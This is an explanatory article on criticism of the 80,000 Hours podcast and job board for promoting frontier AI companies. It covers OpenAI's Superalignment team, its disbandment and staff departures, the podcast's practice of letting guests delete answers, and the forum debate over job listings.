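# Criticism of the 80,000 Hours Podcast's closeness to frontier AI companies

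## 80,000 Hours, its podcast and job board, and the events at OpenAI in 2024

80,000 Hours is a charity that gives free careers advice to people who want their work to do good. It regards the arrival of very powerful AI as the world's most pressing problem. It also interviews staff of frontier AI companies and lists vacancies there. These companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, develop the most capable AI models, and older sources call them "AI labs". Some people who share 80,000 Hours' worries about AI object that the interviews and listings lend the companies its credibility. 80,000 Hours and its defenders reply that neither is an endorsement. Much of the argument took place on two web forums, the Effective Altruism Forum and LessWrong, and only a few people have criticised the podcast explicitly.

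### The organisation and its funders

80,000 Hours is named after the number of hours in a typical career (40 hours a week, 50 weeks a year, for 40 years). Benjamin Todd and Will MacAskill, then at Oxford, gave a lecture on careers in February 2011, and several people in the audience changed their career plans and asked for an organisation. It now has more than 50 full-time staff, according to its "about" page. It developed within effective altruism (EA), the movement that tries to find and do what helps others most, and still considers itself part of EA.

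Most of 80,000 Hours' known large gifts come from Coefficient Giving, a grantmaker whose main funders are Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. According to *Our donors*, a page by 80,000 Hours, the organisation had received about £45 million by January 2026, including more than £20 million from Coefficient Giving. 80,000 Hours takes no advertising or sponsorship. It says that it has never accepted a corporate donation in exchange for promotion, and discloses in a footnote $50,000 from the start-up accelerator Y Combinator, which paid for its place in a programme for non-profits. No frontier AI company appears among the named donors of more than £25,000, although the list also has anonymous entries. The critics do not allege that AI companies paid 80,000 Hours. In *80,000 hours should remove OpenAI from the Job Board*, the forum user Raemon (2024) complained instead that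 OpenAI was getting "free marketing and resources" from it.

### From listening to applying

80,000 Hours intends its services to work as a sequence. According to its review of 2023 to mid-2025, the website, podcast and videos are mainly meant to inform people, and the advising, headhunting and job board are mainly meant to get them into roles (80,000 Hours, 2025). The website has articles called career reviews, each assessing one career path, and one covers working at a frontier AI company. Advisers have spoken one-to-one with more than 7,500 people. The job board lists selected vacancies at other organisations, each with a job card, a short text about the employer. In July 2024, the cards for OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind linked to the career review on frontier AI companies.

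In setting out its current strategy, 80,000 Hours (2026) gives "programmes cross-promote each other" as an example of collaboration. The podcast's episode notes show this in practice. An older episode about careers advice came with links to more than 500 vacancies on the job board and to an application form for a one-to-one call. In May 2026, 80,000 Hours used the notes to an interview with the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio to announce that his organisation, LawZero, was hiring, and linked to its jobs. LawZero is not a frontier AI company, but the example shows how directly the podcast can lead listeners from an interview to jobs at the guest's employer.

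80,000 Hours' *Half-year update* on late 2025 reported a survey of 91 organisations that found about 181 new placements attributable to its job board. Among the 45 organisations with usable answers, applicants from the board made up about a fifth of the top candidates.

### The podcast and its turn towards AI

Rob Wiblin, an economist who had joined 80,000 Hours as head of research, started the podcast in June 2017. He later said on the organisation's second show that the podcast was "born primarily out of laziness" on his part. The episodes are long interviews. According to the directory PlayPodcasts, the median episode length was 2 hours 20 minutes as of mid-2026, and many episodes run past three hours. The team rearranges the recordings to put the most important or engaging parts early.

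Luisa Rodriguez, a former researcher at several EA organisations, became the second host. Zershaaneh Qureshi, who had spent a year studying when transformative AI might arrive, introduced herself as a new host in June 2026. By August, 80,000 Hours was also naming Tom Reed, previously of the UK's AI Security Institute, as a host. None of their published biographies includes a job at a frontier AI company.

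For most of its life the show covered many subjects, from factory farming to nuclear war. That changed in two steps, beginning on 20 March 2025, when 80,000 Hours announced on the EA Forum that it would focus its proactive effort on helping people work on the transition to artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most of the valuable intellectual work people do. It had ranked risks from AI first since 2016, but it now thought it plausible that frontier AI companies would build AGI by 2030, before laws and norms had settled. It would keep its old material online but said it was "hugely raising our bar" for new material on other subjects. The announcement also gave working at an AI company as an example of a role in which a person can accidentally do a great deal of harm.

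The second step was a change to the podcast itself. On 10 November 2025 Michelle Hutchinson, who had taken over its strategy so that Wiblin could concentrate on hosting, set out plans for more episodes, more hosts and new formats, with about 80% of episodes dealing with AI. *Changes to the 80k podcast* (Hutchinson, 2025) put the audience at about 127,000 subscribers and cited a 2023 survey by Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) of people interested in catastrophic risks. Of the respondents who said 80,000 Hours had significantly influenced them, 45% said the podcast was an important part of that influence. If the show does improve the reputation of its guests' employers, it does so among listeners who have changed their plans because of it.

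Listeners who replied to Hutchinson were mostly unhappy, though seldom about the AI companies. Matt Lerner wrote that he listened less and had largely stopped sharing episodes with people outside EA. Yarrow Bouchard asked for guests who doubt that today's language models will lead to AGI. HillaryfromCanada described the people heard on AI risk as "a mirror of the same people causing the risk", but she was objecting to their shared background rather than to their employers. Wiblin agreed that the show had become too narrow, and said he would aim for more unexpected guests and a wider range of topics. He also argued that a less generally interesting show could do more good if it gave useful material to people already working on AI. Some of those people work at the companies. In August 2026 De Santis, advertising jobs on what was by then the "studio team", wrote that the team regularly heard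 from listeners in government and at leading AI companies who found the interviews useful.

### Why the companies supplied both guests and vacancies

80,000 Hours is worried about losing control of advanced AI, so it has an obvious reason to talk to the people trying to prevent that, many of whom work for the companies building the most capable models. Its podcast guests include Dario Amodei, Jack Clark and Chris Olah of Anthropic, Neel Nanda and Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind, and Jan Leike, who led alignment work at OpenAI. An early episode with Paul Christiano was advertised as explaining how OpenAI was "developing real solutions" to the alignment problem, which is how to make AI systems do what people intend. Other guests left OpenAI on bad terms, including the former researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and the former board member Helen Toner. By July 2026, 80,000 Hours had filed 14 of the 277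 episodes on its site under the topic "AI companies" and 63 under AI policy. These counts are by topic, so they do not show how many guests worked for AI companies.

The show's stated purpose tied it more closely to jobs. 80,000 Hours describes it as covering pressing problems "and how you can use your career to solve them", so a guest who explained the research was also, in effect, describing a line of work. The job board listed vacancies for the same reason. Conor Barnes, who ran the board, replied to Raemon that it exists to show people roles in which they can work on the top problems or build career capital, meaning the skills, contacts and credentials that make a person more useful later. A role can meet that test even if the employer as a whole does not.

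All this was easier to defend while OpenAI appeared to be investing heavily in safety.

### What changed opinion of OpenAI

On 5 July 2023 OpenAI announced a new team, Superalignment, to work on controlling AI much smarter than people. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and the chief scientist, would lead it with Leike, and it aimed to solve the core technical problems in four years. OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) conceded that nobody yet had a way to control such systems, and invited machine learning researchers who had never worked on alignment to "make the switch". It also promised the effort "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". Compute is the processing power needed to train and run AI models, and research teams inside an AI company compete for it.

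Six people familiar with the team's work told Fortune that OpenAI did not keep its promise to the team. Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, reported that the team never received anything close to a fifth and that managers routinely refused its requests for extra processors. The wording of the promise was ambiguous. One of Kahn's sources said that the team never learned whether to expect 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or very little until the last year. On the last reading, most of the compute was not yet due in May 2024, but that reading is hard to defend because OpenAI had by then disbanded the team that was supposed to use it. The announcement had also promised the compute to the problem, with "many teams" contributing, so work elsewhere in the company could in principle count. Kahn's sources spoke anonymously, and OpenAI did not respond to his questions.

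In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, but the staff rebelled and he soon returned. Sutskever, who had voted for the dismissal, never returned to work at the company, and several directors involved in it, including Toner, left the board. Toner later said that the directors had learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter, that Altman had not told them he owned the OpenAI startup fund, and that he had repeatedly given them false information about the company's safety processes. She also said that, after she published a research paper, he lied to other directors in order to remove her. Raemon quoted this account in July 2024 as one of the main reasons for distrusting OpenAI. The account comes from one party to the conflict, but it was influential in the forum debate partly because it matched what departing staff were describing.

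Kokotajlo resigned in April 2024. Sutskever's departure became public on 14 May, and Leike posted "I resigned" the next day, according to Popular Science's *OpenAI dissolved its team dedicated to preventing rogue AI*. On 17 May Leike explained why, writing that he had disagreed with the leadership about the company's core priorities for some time, that his team had struggled for compute, and that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". Bloomberg reported the same day that OpenAI had dissolved the Superalignment team and would fold its work into other research, according to Goldman (2024) in Fortune. Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, replied on X that they were grateful to Leike and that OpenAI had to keep improving its safety work "to match the stakes of each new model". They wanted that work to rely more on testing models under development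 than on theory about future ones. Later that month OpenAI set up a safety and security committee.

Around the same time, the news site Vox reported that OpenAI required departing employees to sign a non-disparagement agreement, promising not to criticise the company. Anyone who refused would forfeit equity, and anyone who signed and then criticised OpenAI or acknowledged the clause could lose equity that had already vested. Altman said he had not known of the provision and was "genuinely embarrassed". He said OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and was changing the paperwork.

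Austin and Linch, two people from EA organisations with no inside knowledge of OpenAI, debated how much these contracts mattered in a conversation recorded on 22 May 2024. Austin thought the contracts were close to normal for technology companies, and believed that anyone with something important to reveal would reveal it anyway. Linch replied that an ordinary non-disclosure agreement protects confidential information, whereas these contracts barred all criticism for life and threatened people with the loss of money they had already earned. Such a contract deters people who are undecided about speaking, and when there is no single damning fact, outsiders need many of those people to speak. I think Linch's argument is stronger on the terms that Vox and Fortune described, since by Austin's own account Kokotajlo gave up equity worth several times his other wealth rather than sign. The contracts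 meant that the silence of former employees could no longer reassure anybody.

### How many of the safety staff left

In the July 2024 debate, one commenter asked how anyone could still recommend safety roles at OpenAI after "the whole safety team quit", then withdrew the claim. It was false, as is the variant that OpenAI fired them all. Kahn reported that about 25 people remained on the Superalignment team when OpenAI disbanded it, and that the company told them it would reassign them. *Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024), published that August, gives the best available count for the wider group. Kokotajlo told Goldman that about 16 of the roughly 30 people who had worked on AGI safety were left. The others had left over several months, which he described as "people sort of individually giving up". They included the co-founder John Schulman and the researchers Collin Burns and Jeffrey Wu.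 Some of those who stayed had moved to teams where they could do similar work.

OpenAI fired at least one person, Leopold Aschenbrenner, whom the Superalignment announcement had credited as a contributor. Zvi discussed the dismissal in *OpenAI #8*, relying largely on Aschenbrenner's own account.

OpenAI also continued to publish research. Under the LessWrong copy of *80,000 hours should remove OpenAI from the Job Board*, a commenter pointed to two recent OpenAI papers as plain attempts at safety research. Papers can reflect work done months earlier, so they are weaker evidence than Kokotajlo's head count, which is itself one former employee's estimate. Even without the exaggeration, losing nearly half of a specialist staff within months is serious. Kokotajlo did not regret joining and thought he had "probably made a positive difference", though he wished he had left sooner. Departures continued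 after his count. In October 2024, Miles Brundage, another former podcast guest, resigned, and OpenAI disbanded its AGI readiness team.

### The three disputes

People disagree about whether a long podcast interview with a company's employee also promotes the company. They also disagree about whether 80,000 Hours should have kept listing OpenAI's safety and security vacancies on its job board after the events of May 2024. Another disagreement, about careers advice, is whether someone who fears advanced AI should work for a company that is building it, and whether 80,000 Hours should encourage that choice.

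## Does an interview promote the guest's employer?

The argument about the podcast grew out of one about job listings. On 3 July 2024, in the comments under Raemon's post, a forum user called calebp suggested that 80,000 Hours say on its job board that it did not necessarily endorse OpenAI's other vacancies. Another user, yanni kyriacos, agreed and added that 80,000 Hours should also stop having employees of OpenAI or similar companies on the podcast, because "employer brand Halo Effects are real and significant".

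### The halo-effect argument

A halo effect is people's tendency to think well of something because it appears beside something they already trust. Listeners trust 80,000 Hours to judge which work does good. If Wiblin spends three hours taking an OpenAI employee seriously, some of that trust may pass to the employee and then to OpenAI, and listeners may be more inclined to apply for jobs there. In a second comment under Raemon's post, kyriacos gave the interview with the head of the Superalignment team as an example, arguing that 80,000 Hours was "effectively promoting the work of OpenAI" by running it and that people would want to work there as a result.

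80,000 Hours could answer that it gives its audience plenty of material to make up their own minds. kyriacos expected this answer and thought it unrealistic, since people care about status and mostly do not choose jobs by weighing articles. Many in the audience are also very young and may not be able to imagine the pressure to conform inside a company, for example when colleagues who build more powerful models want to use a safety researcher's findings.

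This explains how an interview could promote an employer without anyone intending it to. But kyriacos offered no evidence about the size of the effect, and calling it "inescapable" goes too far, because an interview that makes a company look evasive or reckless could put applicants off. The effect therefore depends largely on how hard the host presses and what the published episode includes.

### Advance questions and deleted answers

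calebp did not think that an appearance on the show was much of an endorsement. In calebp's view it tells listeners that 80,000 Hours finds a person impressive and interesting, as an invitation from any other interview podcast would. calebp also thought it valuable for OpenAI's employees to explain their views in public to somebody like Wiblin, and wanted more of them on the show, particularly if they would say why they did or did not think AI safety important. A line at the start of each episode disclaiming endorsement of the guest's employer would deal with most of the worry, though calebp doubted that it was needed.

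A user called Rebecca replied that she would agree if 80,000 Hours did not make it so easy for episodes to become "PR vehicles for the companies". She alleged that it had changed its policy some time before to send guests all the questions in advance and let them remove any answers they regretted. A company's press team could then shape the episode, and listeners could not be confident that they were hearing the researcher's own views. Her comment under Raemon's post scored 44 in forum votes, against 8 for calebp's. Her position is narrower than kyriacos's, because 80,000 Hours could address it by changing its editing policy while still inviting the same guests.

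80,000 Hours has confirmed most of what Rebecca said about the practice. About four years after the podcast began, Wiblin and its producer, Keiran Harris, described their methods to two members of an EA group at Georgetown University, and 80,000 Hours published the conversation on its second show. Guests could see all the questions beforehand and cut any they disliked. Afterwards they received a transcript and could delete anything from it or re-record passages. Harris said the show never used anything a guest did not want used. The only difference is that Rebecca said every guest was sent the questions, whereas Wiblin said guests were offered them.

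Wiblin called the result "a very softball interview" and defended it. He argued that people who fear a remark will blow up on social media speak cautiously and check their phrasing with a media adviser. If they know they can delete remarks, they can say what they think and decide later whether it is safe to publish. A hostile interviewer often gets only evasion from a trained guest. Wiblin granted that very powerful people sometimes need hard questions, and that the method would sound "a bit ridiculous" with a politician. But he thought it might work better even with Joe Biden, because Biden "or his media people" could cut any gaffes.

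So Wiblin described the route to influence that worried Rebecca as an advantage. Neither she nor anyone else in the 2024 thread gave an example of an AI company's press team using it, so that part of her claim remains an allegation. The method has an obvious benefit when the guest is an academic with an unusual theory. But a frontier AI company has a commercial interest in what its employees say and can discipline those who speak carelessly. Deletions in an interview with one of them would probably favour the company, and listeners would have no way of noticing them.

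### The Bankman-Fried interview

Critics had in mind the precedent of Wiblin's 2022 interview with Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. Bankman-Fried planned to give away his fortune and was then EA's most celebrated donor. The episode's description recommended that people giving away billions should "swing for the fences", choosing a 10% chance of $15 billion over a certain $1 billion, and called this approach "totally rational". FTX collapsed that November, and a court later convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud.

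Wiblin then wrote on the EA Forum that he did not hold the view the description had seemed to endorse. He said he would lean towards the certain $1 billion and had left out the complications for simplicity. When a user asked what else 80,000 Hours had published that its staff did not believe, he answered that neither the interviews nor their accompanying posts had ever set out the staff's "all-things-considered positions". He described them as a chance to explore ideas, often with people he partly disagreed with. He added that colleagues rarely checked the descriptions for substance, whereas the website's articles went through substantial review. He said of the episode that he had "screwed up a bunch".

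His statement supports the defence that an interview is not an endorsement, but he made it after the audience had heard the interview. The same user told him that people will often take what 80,000 Hours publishes as "what EA thinks", and noted that 50.7% of respondents to the 2020 EA Survey said 80,000 Hours was important in getting them involved in EA.

Two people brought the episode up again under Raemon's post. D0TheMath called the interview "horrendous" and gave it as the main reason for a low opinion of 80,000 Hours' standards of reasoning, with the listing of companies such as OpenAI and Meta probably second. Habryka argued that many people had taken the EA community's word about Bankman-Fried and that this had caused enormous harm. In his view the community, and 80,000 Hours in particular, acts as a kind of rating agency and has to be able to give bad ratings. He was writing about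 job listings, but his point also applies to the podcast. If guests can delete whatever they dislike, an interview with a company's employee is a poor place to give the company a bad rating, and 80,000 Hours would have to do so in another episode with another guest.

### What happened in the interviews

This partial list of interviews with company employees shows how the guests and subjects changed. The Anthropic entries come from 80,000 Hours' archive of material about that company.

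| Year | Guest | Employer at the time | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | Jan Leike | DeepMind | Becoming an alignment researcher |
| 2021 | Chris Olah (two episodes) | Anthropic | The inside of neural networks; working at top AI labs without a degree |
| 2022 | Nova DasSarma | Anthropic | Information security |
| 2023 | Jan Leike | OpenAI | The Superalignment project |
| 2024 | Nick Joseph | Anthropic | Anthropic's safety policy |
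| 2025 | Kyle Fish | Anthropic | Experiments on AI welfare |
| 2025 | Holden Karnofsky | Anthropic | Projects to make AI safer |

Two of these episodes, Leike's first and Olah's second, were about how to get into the work, so it is hard to treat the podcast as only discussion.

Wiblin recorded his 2023 interview with Jan Leike about two weeks after OpenAI announced the Superalignment team. He introduced it as "kind of a big deal" and thought the project had a "frankly bizarre likelihood" of being among the decade's most important events. He also said that the opinions he expressed were basically his own, and that some colleagues probably liked the project less than he did. This disclaimer covered his own enthusiasm, while the one calebp later proposed would have been about the guest's employer.

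Within minutes of the interview starting, Wiblin told Leike that he hoped to discuss "who you're trying to hire", then read out part of OpenAI's announcement, including its appeal for machine learning researchers and engineers to join.

The sharpest early question came from a listener, who asked whether OpenAI was increasing its investment in making models more capable by much more, even while promising alignment research 20% of the compute it had secured so far. According to 80,000 Hours' transcript, Leike answered that the 20% applied to all the compute OpenAI then had or had ordered. He said the right comparison was with OpenAI's earlier spending on alignment, and that the new commitment was more than three times as large. He took the commitment as proof that OpenAI was "really serious about this problem". Wiblin then asked whether the team could get more compute if it ran out, and Leike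 was fairly confident that it could. Neither of them returned to the listener's comparison with investment in capabilities.

Wiblin could not have known that OpenAI would fail to deliver the compute. But the listener had identified the weakness, and Leike's answer gave the audience a more favourable picture of OpenAI than later events justified. Anyone who joined the team because of the interview would have seen OpenAI disband the team within ten months.

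**Nick Joseph, 2024.** Joseph is a co-founder of Anthropic and was its head of training. Wiblin recorded the interview on 30 May 2024, two weeks after Leike resigned from OpenAI, and it came out in August, a month after kyriacos had asked for such interviews to stop. They discussed responsible scaling policies, under which a company tests each new model for dangerous capabilities and adds safeguards as it finds more of them. In his introduction, Wiblin said he was excited to hear why Joseph thought these policies had a lot of merit.

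In its description of the episode, reproduced in a podcast directory as *Nick Joseph on whether Anthropic's AI safety policy is up to the task*, 80,000 Hours asked whether the policies were good enough. It also said that Anthropic was "the most safety focused of the AI companies" and treated the risks of its work as "deadly serious". Those are 80,000 Hours' own words about an employer, so the defence that a guest speaks only for himself does not cover them. Joseph was more guarded about careers. He advised anyone considering work on making models more capable to ask the company's staff how that work would lead to a better outcome, consult safety researchers outside the company, and look at its track record and governance.

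In 2025, Wiblin interviewed Holden Karnofsky for about four and a half hours and raised most of the serious objections to Anthropic. The 80,000 Hours transcript, *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, shows that Wiblin pressed some of them much harder than others.

Wiblin repeatedly questioned Karnofsky about whether Anthropic's participation speeds up a race. Karnofsky argued that if Anthropic withdrew, its rivals would be delighted and carry on, because most of them do not want to slow down. Wiblin asked whether losing one of about five leading companies would ease the pressure at all. He then suggested that the race might have been easier to slow in 2019, when the few companies involved had more worried leaders, and finally that today's leaders might be more frightened than they admit. Karnofsky partly agreed about 2019 but rejected the last suggestion.

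Wiblin also said that OpenAI's broken promises had left many people, including him to some extent, feeling duped, and asked why Anthropic would turn out differently. Karnofsky, who had sat on OpenAI's board for four years, declined to discuss OpenAI. He said nobody needed to trust any AI company, and that anyone judging one should look at its whole record rather than a single pledge. Wiblin replied that Anthropic must surely make a stronger case to the people it wants to hire. Karnofsky said he would take a recruit through about 20 examples of responsible conduct.

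Wiblin was gentler on other subjects. He asked how Anthropic could compete while paying a "safety tax", the cost of safety work that its rivals skip, and added that competition was getting fiercer. He then said he was "weakening off on the hardball questions" and asked what he called "a very generous question", inviting Karnofsky to praise Anthropic's management. Karnofsky pointed out that the manager in question was his wife. When Wiblin asked whether Anthropic argued loudly enough for strong regulation, Karnofsky mostly declined to give a view because he was not on the policy team. Wiblin then offered a defence in his next question, suggesting that the company might be wise to avoid proposals that would later look naive.

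At the end Wiblin asked Karnofsky to inspire listeners to "check out the 80,000 Hours job board or the Anthropic job board". Karnofsky said it was "insane" for people concerned about AI not to have at least looked for a job in AI safety. Earlier he had said that not everyone should work at Anthropic and that organisations outside the AI companies were doing amazing work. Even so, Wiblin's request is the clearest case of the podcast advertising a guest's employer, and it came more than a year after the complaint about halo effects.

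### Karnofsky's ties and their disclosure

Karnofsky co-founded Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), 80,000 Hours' largest donor, and led it for seven years. He has worked at Anthropic since early 2025, and his wife, Daniela Amodei, is its president and a co-founder.

80,000 Hours disclosed these connections. In his opening remarks Wiblin named Amodei as a co-founder and said that Open Philanthropy was 80,000 Hours' largest donor. On the web page, 80,000 Hours added that Karnofsky's marriage gives him a big financial stake in Anthropic's success. It had made similar disclosures with a 2023 interview, before Karnofsky joined the company. In the 2025 interview Wiblin also raised the problem with Karnofsky directly, estimating his family's stake at tens or conceivably hundreds of millions of dollars. Karnofsky called the concern "totally legitimate" and said that listeners should not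 simply trust him. Wiblin objected that most people lack the information to judge a company's arguments for themselves, and Karnofsky agreed that this was hard to avoid.

Disclosure lets listeners discount what Karnofsky says about Anthropic. It does less to address 80,000 Hours' decisions to invite him and to mention Anthropic's vacancies. Nothing suggests that the donor influenced either decision. The critics did not allege this either, and nobody in the thread under Raemon's post mentioned Karnofsky, although his 2023 interview was already a year old. Karnofsky stated the general concern more plainly than they did. He told Wiblin that, because of his connections, money from Open Philanthropy could create "a real and perceived conflict of interest" for organisations working on AI, though he thought the problem was fading now that he had left.

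### Wiblin's defence of Anthropic

The distinction between host and guest doesn't apply when the host speaks alone, as Wiblin (2026) did in *Are Anthropic and its supporters hypocritical, naive, and anti-democratic?*, where he took Anthropic's side in its dispute with the US Department of Defense. Anthropic's contract barred the department from using its models for mass domestic surveillance or letting AI alone decide to kill. The Trump administration demanded that Anthropic drop both limits, and Anthropic refused. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth then declared the company a "supply chain risk". That label, previously reserved for foreign adversaries, bars a company from federal contracts and cuts it off from other firms that supply the government.

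One of the three criticisms Wiblin answered was that it was hypocritical to ask for government control of AI and then object when the government exercised it. Wiblin, who had spent years asking for more oversight, replied that it matters what a government does with its control. A person can support a fire chief's power to close streets and still object when he closes them to collect bribes.

The analyst Ben Thompson had argued that Anthropic was naive, because no state will let a private company build something so powerful on its own terms. Wiblin thought Thompson had slipped from predicting the government's behaviour to excusing it. He also argued that a government worried about private power would have acted against the whole industry, but that this one had punished a single company and accepted from OpenAI the same conditions for ending a contract.

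Palmer Luckey, the founder of the military contractor Anduril, thought it undemocratic for executives to set limits on the armed forces. Wiblin conceded that this might be a fair reason to end the contract and find another supplier, but he denied that democracy requires a company to sell on whatever terms the government sets or be destroyed.

These arguments do not depend on Anthropic being a good place to work, or even a safe company, and OpenAI and Microsoft also opposed the designation. But Wiblin presented one frontier AI company to his audience as the wronged party, and he did not repeat the disclosures he had made six months earlier about Karnofsky and the donor. Neither the episode nor its web page mentions any connection between 80,000 Hours and Anthropic, though one sentence would have been enough to disclose it. The omission is less serious than it would have been in an interview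 with Karnofsky, who had left the donor by then.

The podcast has covered some AI companies more favourably than others. 80,000 Hours' *Author archive* for Harris includes a November 2024 interview about "OpenAI's gambit to ditch its nonprofit". 80,000 Hours later released an emergency episode on the same subject, telling listeners not to believe OpenAI's "spin". The guest was a lawyer who had helped to write a public letter against the plan. In October 2026 Wiblin devoted a solo episode to urging staff at frontier AI companies to reassess their work. These episodes are evidence against the idea that the show promotes AI companies in general. They fit better with a show whose coverage was hopeful about OpenAI's safety work in 2023, then became critical of OpenAI's leadership, and remained more favourable to Anthropic.

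### What listeners infer

calebp and kyriacos disagreed about what goes on in a listener's head. If listeners conclude only that the guest is interesting, an interview does an employer little good beyond publicity. If they conclude that 80,000 Hours approves of the employer, kyriacos is largely right, whatever Wiblin intends.

80,000 Hours' own descriptions of the show give listeners some reason to draw the second conclusion. Wiblin told the Georgetown students that he looked for people "really worth listening to". In the same conversation, Harris, 80,000 Hours' producer, said that many listeners had changed careers directly because of the podcast. He also described people who listen for entertainment for a couple of years and then start to think that perhaps they should work on AI. The 80,000 Hours website files its Anthropic archive under the heading "Top-recommended organisations". The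 heading may be left over from the site's navigation, but a listener who looks up an Anthropic guest's employer there will find it under that heading.

This evidence shows that the podcast moves people towards a field, but not that interviews move them towards particular companies or that listeners mistake an invitation for approval. Owen Cotton-Barratt thought that many readers took job listings as endorsements, but said he would change his mind if a survey found that fewer than 10% of the job board's visitors did. Raemon's commenters did not propose the same test for the podcast, but it would be easy to run. 80,000 Hours already sends volunteer listeners a feedback form a few days after each episode, and could add a question about what they now think of the guest's employer.

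## The dispute over OpenAI's listings on the job board

Complaints about the job board began more than a year before Raemon's post. In May 2023 a forum user called Remmelt Ellen emailed 80,000 Hours to object that it listed vacancies at OpenAI and Anthropic under AI safety. Ellen argued that both companies were fuelling a race to build more powerful models, and suspected that more than half of the board's readers knew little about this. Some of the jobs, such as IT support at OpenAI and product management at Anthropic, also had no obvious link to safety.

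Staff removed one listing, a software engineering job that looked closer to capabilities work than it had when they posted it. For the other listings, they referred Ellen to articles on the website. Ellen took the complaint to the EA Forum in February 2024. According to Ellen's later comment under Raemon's post, staff again removed one listing and pointed to their articles. Ellen asked why they had not checked such listings before posting them.

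In February 2024, 80,000 Hours openly defended listing jobs outside safety. Benjamin Hilton wrote for the organisation that working at an AI company could be the best step for some readers "even in non-safety roles", and that this was the core reason for listing them. Five months later, Barnes told Raemon that the board used to include roles that seemed "more tangentially safety-related", which understated how broad the old policy had been.

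### Raemon's argument for removing OpenAI

Raemon wanted 80,000 Hours and similar organisations to stop listing any OpenAI jobs. OpenAI had broken its promise of compute to the Superalignment team, and by Toner's account Altman had misled the board, so Raemon saw no reason to trust the company's commitments. He counted two waves of departures by alignment researchers. He gave little weight to the first group's silence because he guessed that most of them had signed non-disparagement agreements.

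Raemon accepted that good people may sometimes have to work with harmful companies, but he doubted that they could do much at OpenAI. He gave two reasons: its structure and culture seemed to leave safety staff with little influence, and some of those who had tried were leaving because they no longer expected it to behave responsibly. In the comments, though, he said he would not bet that Leike and Kokotajlo wanted everyone else to leave, and would bet only weakly that they objected to the job listings as written.

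Raemon's argument against the job board in particular concerned who uses it. He thought a few people could do good at OpenAI if they had a plan for handling its culture and could distinguish research that mainly helps safety from research that mainly improves the product. He put the threshold at roughly the 99.5th percentile of people in EA, and expected anyone that capable to hear about jobs through contacts. He disagreed with the career review on frontier AI companies but didn't object to it in principle, because it at least set out the considerations. His percentile was a guess, and nobody in the thread had data on who applied to OpenAI through the board.

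Raemon conceded that a competent person might do good in an information security job at OpenAI, protecting its models and systems from theft, whatever the company's safety culture. He still wanted those listings removed because he thought OpenAI had exploited the EA community and should find its own security staff, but he admitted that he had no decisive argument for this stance. He also did not expect a boycott to change OpenAI's behaviour. When Ben Millwood asked how much leverage EA had, Raemon agreed that it had basically none and said he cared more about how the listings affected the community's own thinking.

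In his view, OpenAI could regain some standing only through actions it would be unlikely to take if it merely wanted recruits. He would reassess the company if Altman left, but not if Altman apologized. He would also give some weight to senior leaders or new board members who admitted what had gone wrong, held Altman accountable and explained what would make them change their plans for building larger models. A successor to the Superalignment team would not be enough, because OpenAI might do only the minimum needed to look good.

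### Barnes's defence of the remaining listings

Barnes replied within two hours. He agreed that OpenAI had been manipulative and said he had lost confidence that it would prioritise existential safety. But he did not think of the board as endorsing the organisations it listed. Since the news of May 2024, he had limited the OpenAI listings to roles in information security and direct safety work, a small share of the company's vacancies.

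Barnes argued for the security jobs on the grounds that even a reckless OpenAI would want to keep its models from competitors, and that the world is safer if the models do not leak. This argument holds up well against Raemon's complaints because it relies on the company's self-interest, not its honesty. Barnes also thought it good for talented people to take the safety jobs, even if safety staff lacked political power and their work came second to capabilities work. That is harder to defend, because safety researchers can change what OpenAI does only if they have compute and managers who will act on their results. Rebecca, the critic of the podcast's editing policy, added that a technical researcher without resources cannot even build much career capital.

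In the board's FAQ, 80,000 Hours states the principle more strongly than Barnes did, writing that a listing means "we endorse the role, not the organisation". The policy therefore depends on judging each role correctly. According to the same FAQ, staff who already know an organisation and a type of role normally spend less than a minute on the details of a vacancy. They may have studied the employer at length beforehand, but a minute is only enough to read an advertisement, and Raemon's next objection was that OpenAI's advertisements could mislead.

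### Whether OpenAI's safety jobs were really about safety

Safetywashing means presenting ordinary or harmful AI work as safety work. Raemon asked how Barnes would notice if OpenAI created unhelpful jobs and called them "alignment". His example was a research post in Alignment Science that the board was then listing. The duties included writing code for training models, running experiments and finding ways to use language models in alignment research. OpenAI wanted applicants who hoped to keep powerful AI under human control, but also ones eager to "push the frontiers" of what language models could do. Raemon thought it 60% likely that this was a capabilities job with token attention to alignment.

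Barnes answered that he increasingly judged OpenAI's teams rather than individual advertisements, and that he already left out some "safety-ish" roles because he doubted their focus. He was keen for people to join Alignment Science, which OpenAI described as working on ways to make AI follow human intent even when people can no longer supervise it directly. He also supported Preparedness, the team that tracks catastrophic risks from new models. He was less sure about Safety Systems, where he saw a greater risk of safety work blending into product work. He would be less inclined to list a team's roles if it published no relevant safety research within about a year, or if OpenAI rewrote its stated goal to put less weight on safety.

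Barnes declined to give a probability but did not expect the team descriptions to be "straightforward lies". Raemon replied that the broken compute promise had already shown that OpenAI's written statements were worth little. Even without lying, the company could call work on current models "alignment" when it does little to help control much more capable ones. The staff might believe in that work and be wrong about its value. Barnes's tests would miss this failure, since a team can publish regularly and keep an admirable goal while its research mostly makes products easier to sell.

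A job can involve sincere safety research and still be a bad one to recommend. The word "safetywashing" tends to merge these two issues, but commenters on Raemon's LessWrong post separated them. One would have been shocked if OpenAI had pushed people hired for the advertised role into capabilities research against their will. Another had heard of staff coming under heavy pressure to make their safety work useful for products. A third thought it about 55% likely that an OpenAI "safety" role had much to do with existential safety, but only about 25% likely that it did more good than harm for existential safety.

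A commenter asked whether 80,000 Hours would advertise an environmental manager's job at British Petroleum. The manager might clean up real spills, but could also improve the company's reputation and so help it avoid regulation. The person who replied did not find the BP listing obviously absurd, and thought there were considerations on both sides in both the oil and AI industries.

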